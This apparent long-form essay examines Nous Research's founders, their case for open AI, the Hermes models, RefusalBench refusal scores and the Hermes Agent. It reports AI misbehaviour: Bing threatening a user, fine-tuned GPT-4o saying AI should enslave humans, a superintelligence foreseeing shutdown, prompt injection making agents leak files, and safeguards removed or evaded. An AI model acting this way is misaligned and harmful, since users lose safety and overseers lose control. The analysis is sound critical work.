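When Quesnelle considered whether everyone should have atomic bombs too, he said "I don't know". He then argued that governments can control the rare materials a bomb needs, but nobody can control matrix multiplication. His case for wide access therefore depends heavily on the claim that restriction is impossible.

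### Can anyone slow it down?

Malhotra argued in July 2025 that the race for computing power makes a pause unrealistic and that it is better to build that power openly. Quesnelle thinks the question of whether anyone should have developed AI is moot.

They are right that the arithmetic is free, but chips are scarce, and that shortage is why Quesnelle started work on distributed training. He said the special cables that join GPUs in a data centre cost about $1,000 a foot, and he expects future wars to involve access to chipmaking and rare minerals. Frontier AI therefore needs scarce physical things that governments can count and inspect. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises the possibility that chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could gain time. In *Import AI 421*, Clark describes a list of technical tools for slowing or stopping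 AI progress, drawn up by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. The list includes limits on releasing powerful open-weight models.

A race gives one company a good reason not to stop alone, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the companies can't all slow down together, since each would give up less if it knew the others were slowing down too. Some of the competitors now say they want this. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* quotes Jack Clark, the author of *Import AI* and a cofounder of Anthropic, calling in 2026 for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

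OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The suggested measure is perplexity, a measure of prediction that Peng and Quesnelle also used to test longer contexts.

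This partly answers a challenge Quesnelle made in 2025, when he said he never heard the leaders of AI companies conclude that the danger was great enough to stop. He said he would believe them more readily if they offered to leave the field and give up their shares. Altman and Brockman have offered neither, but they have proposed a limit that would bind their own company.

It is still only a proposal. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity, the proposed measure, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. So Malhotra may still turn out to be right in practice. But since July 2025, leading companies have begun discussing how to slow down, and he can no longer assume that they don't want to.

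Open developers are a problem for any such agreement. If the leading companies stopped at some limit and everyone else kept going, open models would reach that limit and then pass it. The agreement would have to cover open developers too, and they would see that as the concentration of power they have warned about. Some of their allies already see a campaign against them. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz*, the investor defends open models against a "growing push" to restrict them. Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss new government restrictions in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*, where Clément Delangue, whose company hosts open models, argues for competition over consolidation. Both men have money at stake, as do the companies that would write the limits.

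Distributed training could make enforcement harder by spreading a run over places that inspectors don't watch. The effect is small for now because DeMo works best with a few data centres, which are about as easy to find as any others.

### What Quesnelle thinks people are for

Quesnelle is a Catholic and has talked about AI in church settings for some years. In *The Church and Artificial Intelligence*, a Detroit Catholic podcast episode from about 2024, he said that people should harness AI rather than fear it. He and the other guest, the founder of a Catholic AI company, said that the Church might soon need an encyclical on AI. Pope Leo XIV published one, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026.

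Quesnelle had just finished reading it when he spoke to Detroit Catholic for *Archdiocese of Detroit to host AI conference on the heels of* (2026). He liked that the text offers a framework instead of detailed policies, and picked out two of its principles, human dignity and "the common destination of all goods", the Catholic teaching that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. That teaching would make a good religious argument for open AI, though he didn't use it as one in the article.

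Quesnelle was more interested in what happens to people when a machine can do their work better. At the June conference he quoted the pope's criticism of the idea that people must earn their worth by being efficient. Quesnelle's reading of Genesis supports that criticism. He said Western Christians have often taken "in our image" to refer to human reason, but an older reading holds that God made people for a relationship with him. If that is what makes humans special, a machine that reasons can't take it away. He also told the conference that AI borrows from the logos, the rational order that Christians believe God gave to the world.

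Quesnelle also has a less religious version of this view. Understanding used to be valuable because nothing got done without it. If AI ends that, he thinks people should still work things out for themselves, because no other person or machine can understand something for them. He worries that students will use AI like a textbook with all the answers in the back. But he also hopes it will let people do things they are bad at, as he once hoped to write stories with it.

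Quesnelle's faith matters most to his position on superintelligence, which he considers a serious danger. He said that unplugging a machine smarter than any human wouldn't work, because it would have foreseen the attempt, and that anyone who tries to specify safe goals for it may get one detail wrong, like a person making a careless wish to a genie. Asked how this would turn out, he said he was undecided but believed that "everything will ultimately be alright", because he is a devout Catholic. He added that he would be more concerned if he were a materialist.

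That is unusually honest, and it leaves a gap in the public case for open AI. Anyone can weigh his arguments about concentrated power and legal responsibility. But he offers people who don't share his religion no comparable argument about the possibility that an openly available system escapes everyone's control.

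## Malhotra and Teknium on how models should behave

Quesnelle argues mostly about who should have AI, while Malhotra and Teknium have worked more on how models should behave. Malhotra thinks the polite chat assistant is only one of many characters a model can produce. Teknium has spent years training models to do what the user asks, including things that OpenAI or Anthropic would train their models to refuse. The two views fit together because, if the assistant is a role, its refusals are part of that role, and users could write a different one.

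### The assistant as one character among many

Malhotra said in a San Francisco talk in spring 2024 that "the assistant isn't the weights" but something "drummed up by the weights". The talk appears in Latent Space's *This World Does Not Exist*.

Malhotra started from base models, which continue a run of tweets with more tweets and a forum thread with more posts. These models have learned from many kinds of writer and have no single voice. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it on conversations in which a helpful assistant answers a user, with markers showing where each turn ends. The model then nearly always answers as the assistant, but Malhotra thinks it can still write in the other voices.

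Malhotra's demonstration was WorldSim, which Nous had introduced that March. He had Claude 3, Anthropic's chat model, act as a text terminal, a window where programmers type commands and read the results. The terminal had no real files, so when Malhotra looked for folders, Claude invented plausible ones. In a folder of technology companies, it opened Anthropic's without being asked. Malhotra found a program there that simulated a universe, and he ran it.

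He added Twitter to this universe but forgot to say when it should begin, so Claude created it along with the universe. The first tweet came 4.5 billion years later, and "flame wars ignite immediately". He also asked for a focus group of cloak experts, who approved of a cloak.

According to Malhotra, large models have learned how the world works, for example that a bouncy ball bounces and floats, and can use this knowledge to keep an imagined world consistent. He told the audience not to expect accurate numbers. He also suggested giving the simulation real market data and asking how customers would react to a product, but that would require the accuracy he had just told them not to expect. Even if the simulated customers seem convincing, their reactions are weak evidence about real buyers until someone compares the two.

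Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* traces the idea of a pretend computer to AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-2, and to Jonas Degrave of DeepMind, who had ChatGPT imitate a computer soon after its release. Malhotra credited the theory to "a few other people" without naming them, but his talk of a "simulator" behind the assistant matches *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, which can produce many different things without being any of them.

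Malhotra found some support in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The prompt, which Amanda Askell of Anthropic had published, described "the assistant" in the third person. He took this as a sign that she also separated the character from the model, though the wording is weak evidence for that.

The odd behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 is better evidence. It usually answered like any assistant, but Petillo recalls in *Interview with Robert Kralisch on Simulators* that it threatened one user and, in another conversation, claimed to have hacked its developers' webcams. Simulator theory explains this as a shift from one character to another.

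*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, supports part of Malhotra's view. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally unsafe in both sets, so the first set most likely taught the model to play someone who deceives people. But this also limits Malhotra's slogan, because the researchers changed the character by changing the weights.

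*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Malhotra and Quesnelle co-wrote, describes a way to change the model's character without more training. Chat software labels each turn with the speaker's role, and the team changed the model's label from "assistant" to "me". With a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 often began to talk like a peer, in a steadier voice and with fewer reminders that it was an AI. Other models did not respond in the same way. The report gives sample responses and doesn't count how often the change occurred, but the samples suggest that how easily a model drops the assistant character depends on how its developer trained it.

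Malhotra dislikes the field's preference for models that can't drop the assistant persona. In a 2024 talk he said GPT-4's assistant "pops up in your face". He blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones those people prefer.

He is right that something gets lost, since a novelist may need a villain who doesn't keep apologising. But most people want help with an email or some code, and a predictable character is useful to them. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) give an example of the alternative. They left the system prompt of their largest model empty and asked it who it was. It replied that it didn't know, asked where it was, and said its mind felt foggy.

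### How Teknium made Hermes

Hermes began as a copy of GPT-4's knowledge. Malhotra told the story in a February 2024 interview, Practical AI's *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs*. A Stanford group had made a model called Alpaca by training Llama on questions and answers collected from an OpenAI model. Malhotra compared this method, called distillation, to an expert with 15 years of study telling a beginner the parts that matter.

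Malhotra and Teknium had each started a similar data set using only GPT-4, which was more expensive and gave better answers. Malhotra had access to some GPUs, so he suggested combining the data. They first used it to train a model that others had already fine-tuned, and the result was "okay". Their second attempt started from the base Llama model and became Hermes. Hermes did so well on benchmarks that people accused them of training on the test questions, but Malhotra said they hadn't known what benchmarks were.

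The aim was to keep what GPT-4 knew and leave out its safety training, so that people could talk about subjects OpenAI's model might refuse to discuss. Malhotra called the result "uncensored". Teknium then took over the series, and Malhotra told Practical AI that he had not worked on it since the first model. Teknium also released OpenHermes, because some of the original training data had never been public.

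Nous's models were meant to be independent, but they were trained on answers from OpenAI's own model. Malhotra acknowledged that their output sometimes named OpenAI as their maker. Training on another model's answers can also pass on its refusals, so for Hermes 3, in August 2024, Teknium's team removed refusals from the data. The final dataset had about 390 million tokens, of which 61% were general instructions and the rest included mathematics, code and role-play.

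Teknium and colleagues wanted Hermes to follow its instructions "exactly and neutrally", whereas commercial models might refuse on moral grounds. The system prompt determines much of the model's behavior. In one example, the prompt specified an attentive assistant who spoke only like Shakespeare, and the model correctly answered that "strawberry" has "a trio" of the letter "r". "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", they wrote. They argued that a model can do little by itself, so guardrails belong in the systems people build around it, and that putting them in the model risked ruling out whole lines of thought in advance.

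Teknium's Hermes models comply more readily with what users ask, but they don't follow instructions more precisely. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Hermes 3 scored below Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 at all three sizes, with 84.9 against 87.1 for the largest and 62.3 against 80.2 for the smallest. A year later, the largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 in reasoning mode, while the four models it was compared with all scored at least 90.

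For Hermes 4, in August 2025, the data grew to about 19 billion tokens, nearly fifty times as much. Language models wrote most of it through a system called DataForge, which works roughly like this:

1. It takes a passage from the web and has a model rewrite it as another kind of text. A Wikipedia article might become a rap song.
2. A model writes a task based on the new text, such as an analysis of the song's rhetoric or a programming problem it inspired.
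3. Another step produces an answer.
4. A different model grades the answer on points such as relevance, style and tone. If it fails, the system tries again and eventually discards it.

The model that grades an answer always has different weights from the one that wrote it, because models can give their own writing higher scores. The team also trained Hermes on the intermediate steps, which taught it to write tasks and grade answers. For other examples, the team invented users, including one who complained in all lowercase that a dashboard for tracking poultry disease slowed down with more than 100 farms loaded. For reasoning tasks, the team used about a thousand automatic checkers and kept the attempts that reached a correct result.

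A data set made this way is hard to call neutral, because someone chose what the grader should reward and the models that wrote the answers had tendencies that came from their own developers.

The smallest Hermes 4 model also had trouble ending its reasoning. In 60% of its attempts at one set of programming problems, it reached its token limit before finishing. The team cut its long reasoning off at 30,000 tokens and trained the model only on the decision to stop there. The failure rate dropped to 0.1%, and its score rose from 28.6 to 42.5.

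### Measuring refusals

To test willingness, Nous made RefusalBench. The team chose 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the team averaged the scores over five runs. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where the test rewards refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. Teknium and colleagues reported these scores, among others:

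| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, not reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Hermes 4 405B was built on Llama 3.1, so most of the difference in how often the two models refuse comes from post-training. OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights, but it refused more often than OpenAI's closed models, so publishing a model's weights and removing its refusals are separate decisions.

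Reasoning also makes models more willing to answer. The report gives scores with and without reasoning for seven models, including some from other developers, and all seven scored higher with it. The smallest Hermes 4 went from 39.9 to 74.3. Perhaps a model that thinks for longer is more likely to find a harmless reading of the request, though the scores alone can't show that.

A serious weakness of the test is that, outside the three exceptions, it penalizes a model as much for refusing someone who means harm as for refusing a novelist. It also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B*, the download page for the smallest model, presents a high score as "conforming to your values, without censorship". But the exceptions reflect Nous's values. Those values are good, and the exceptions show that Nous also thinks a developer should sometimes overrule the user.

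Quesnelle told TWiT in October 2025 that "neutrally aligned" means users can tune and control the model themselves. That is a reasonable goal, but "adjustable" would be a more accurate word.

### When the user means harm

Teknium's argument for putting guardrails in the surrounding system works for a company that sells a product based on Hermes, since the company can filter the model's inputs and outputs. It doesn't work when someone downloads the model and runs it alone, because that person builds the system and can leave the guardrails out. A refusal by the model might then have been the only obstacle, and nobody can recall the model after it has been downloaded.

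How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI tested the risk more directly before releasing gpt-oss that August, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open models could do. That was reassuring about open models in mid-2025, but they have improved a great deal since.

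In its ethics essay, Nous Research compares AI to a hammer, which can build a house or kill someone. It also accuses parts of the industry of deliberately mixing up catastrophic risks with "whether or not an LLM can say controversial things". The second point is a good one, because refusing to write a rude joke doesn't protect anyone from a disease. But RefusalBench also mixes the two by putting nearly all refusals into one score. Nous could add weapons of mass destruction to its three exceptions and still let people write whatever fiction they liked.

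A stronger defence is that refusals in an open model are cheap to remove. Fine-tuning the smallest Hermes 3 took 147 hours of GPU time, which costs a few hundred dollars to rent. If Teknium didn't remove them, someone else could, so whoever first releases a capable base model makes the more important decision. Still, a finished model from a well-known company saves a careless or malicious person the work of fine-tuning one.

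Malhotra also said in February 2024 that anyone who used the right words could get around the safeguards of even the most censored closed models. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and fix the weaknesses they exploit.

A more ordinary danger is that the model mistakes a distressed user for someone playing a part. Teknium and colleagues included a simulated distressed user in their tests of behaviour, and they praised Hermes 4 for staying in character in fiction without repeated disclaimers, which writers will like. But a model can't always tell who is writing fiction, and Nous's exception for suicide and self-harm suggests the company recognises the problem.

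Nous argues in its essay that if technologists can't yet define open-source AI, it is "too early for bureaucrats to regulate it". The essay cites the Open Source Initiative's then-unfinished definition, which the initiative published in October 2024. The argument was weak even before then, because a law can set rules for dangerous capabilities without defining open source.

### When the model can act

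In 2024 Teknium and colleagues wrote that language models had "very limited direct agency". Hermes Agent gives them much more. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page advertises scheduled jobs that run unattended, a web browser, connections to email and messaging services, and helper agents with their own terminals. By Teknium's reasoning, guardrails belong in systems like this one, which Nous itself is now building.

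Nous does provide some. Users can have the agent run its commands on their own computer, on another machine they connect to, in a Docker or Singularity container, or on the cloud service Modal. A container limits the damage from a mistake because a program inside it can reach only what the user has allowed, whereas a mistaken command run directly on the user's computer can delete real files.

The user makes the choice, which fits Quesnelle's dog rule. This arrangement suited the programmers who first installed Hermes Agent from a terminal. But the desktop app is also for people who have never heard of Docker and can't easily judge the risk.

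An agent also makes it harder to say who the user is. A web page or an email can contain text written to look like an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. A chatbot that follows it may give a bad answer, but an agent may send someone's files to a stranger. Training a model to follow instructions readily could make this worse unless it also learns whose instructions to follow. Memory adds to the problem because an agent that saves its methods can save a bad one and reuse it.

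Hermes Agent can run on more than 300 models through Nous's subscription service, so its caution depends partly on which model the user picks. Users can also describe the character they want in a file called soul.md, which puts Malhotra's view of personas into practice. Yang uses his to tell the agent to avoid flattery and to respect his privacy in group chats. The privacy request is a security rule, and a written request is a weak way to enforce one. Malhotra himself said in 2024 that system prompts were fairly easy to get around. Limiting which files and accounts the agent can open would protect Yang even if the model ignored his request.
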